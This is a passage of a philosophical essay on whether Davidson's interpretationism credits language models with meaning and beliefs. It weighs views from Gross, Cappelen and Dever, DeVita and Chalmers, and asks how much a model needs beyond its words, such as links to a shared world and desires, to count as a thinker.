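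Davidson's deeper disagreement with Lewis's approach is over whether there are facts about meaning beyond those settled by the evidence open to a radical interpreter. Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, explains that for Davidson there are none, so if two interpretations fit that evidence equally well, neither is uniquely right. Gross suggests that findings from psycholinguistics and neuroscience may challenge this, since they might favour one interpretation over another that fits all the public evidence. The challenge is more pressing for language models, because researchers can inspect and alter them so freely. An interpretationist can answer that the internal evidence only helps us predict what the model would do in untried cases. That answer works for the Othello network, where the internal change led to different moves, but it would not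 work for two models that always behaved alike and differed only inside.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models have robust internal representations according to several leading theories, but that the evidence is inconclusive on whether the models have stable dispositions to act. Evidence about a model's internal representations therefore doesn't remove the need to study its behaviour.

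### How much has to fit together?

In 1990, Davidson's main complaint about computers was that they lacked the many other thoughts needed to have any one thought. A traveller might learn from a computer that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays. Davidson wrote that the computer didn't know this, because it didn't know what a flight was, where Turin was or that Tuesday was a day of the week. He allowed that programmers could add such information, and current language models can discuss all of these things at length. They have much more breadth than the machines he had in mind, so his remaining objections concern what connects their words to the world and whether they want anything.

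Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that models already have understanding, beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions, and infer the rest. Answering a question suggests knowledge, and knowledge implies belief. Davidson accepted connections of this kind but argued in the opposite direction. He held that a machine can play chess only if it wants to win, and can want to win only if it has many other desires, so he considered talk of chess-playing computers metaphorical. An interpreter therefore should not start from "The model answered the question", because she would already be crediting the model with the attitudes she is trying to discover.

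Cappelen and Dever also reply to objections that models lack bodies or links to the world, arguing that models have these in the relevant sense or that cognition doesn't require them. They appeal to how much human abilities differ. Davidson agreed that the details of the senses don't matter, since blind people can perceive the same things as sighted people. But blind people touch and hear those things, so the comparison does little to support the case for a model that has only read about them.

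Some philosophers see such generous conclusions as a reason to reject interpretationism. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that the view attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. Chalmers avoids the dispute by talking about quasi-beliefs, which a system has if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the term useful and notes that Chalmers defines it purely by stipulation. A researcher can study a model's quasi-beliefs without claiming that they are beliefs.

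Davidson's interpretationism is stricter than DeVita's objection suggests, because it requires a history and links to a shared world as well as coherent answers. He also thought that being a thinker is a matter of degree, as in a growing child. On his view, a model with tools that had opened and changed many files might come to mean something by "file", while its word "squid" would still depend entirely on people who had seen one.
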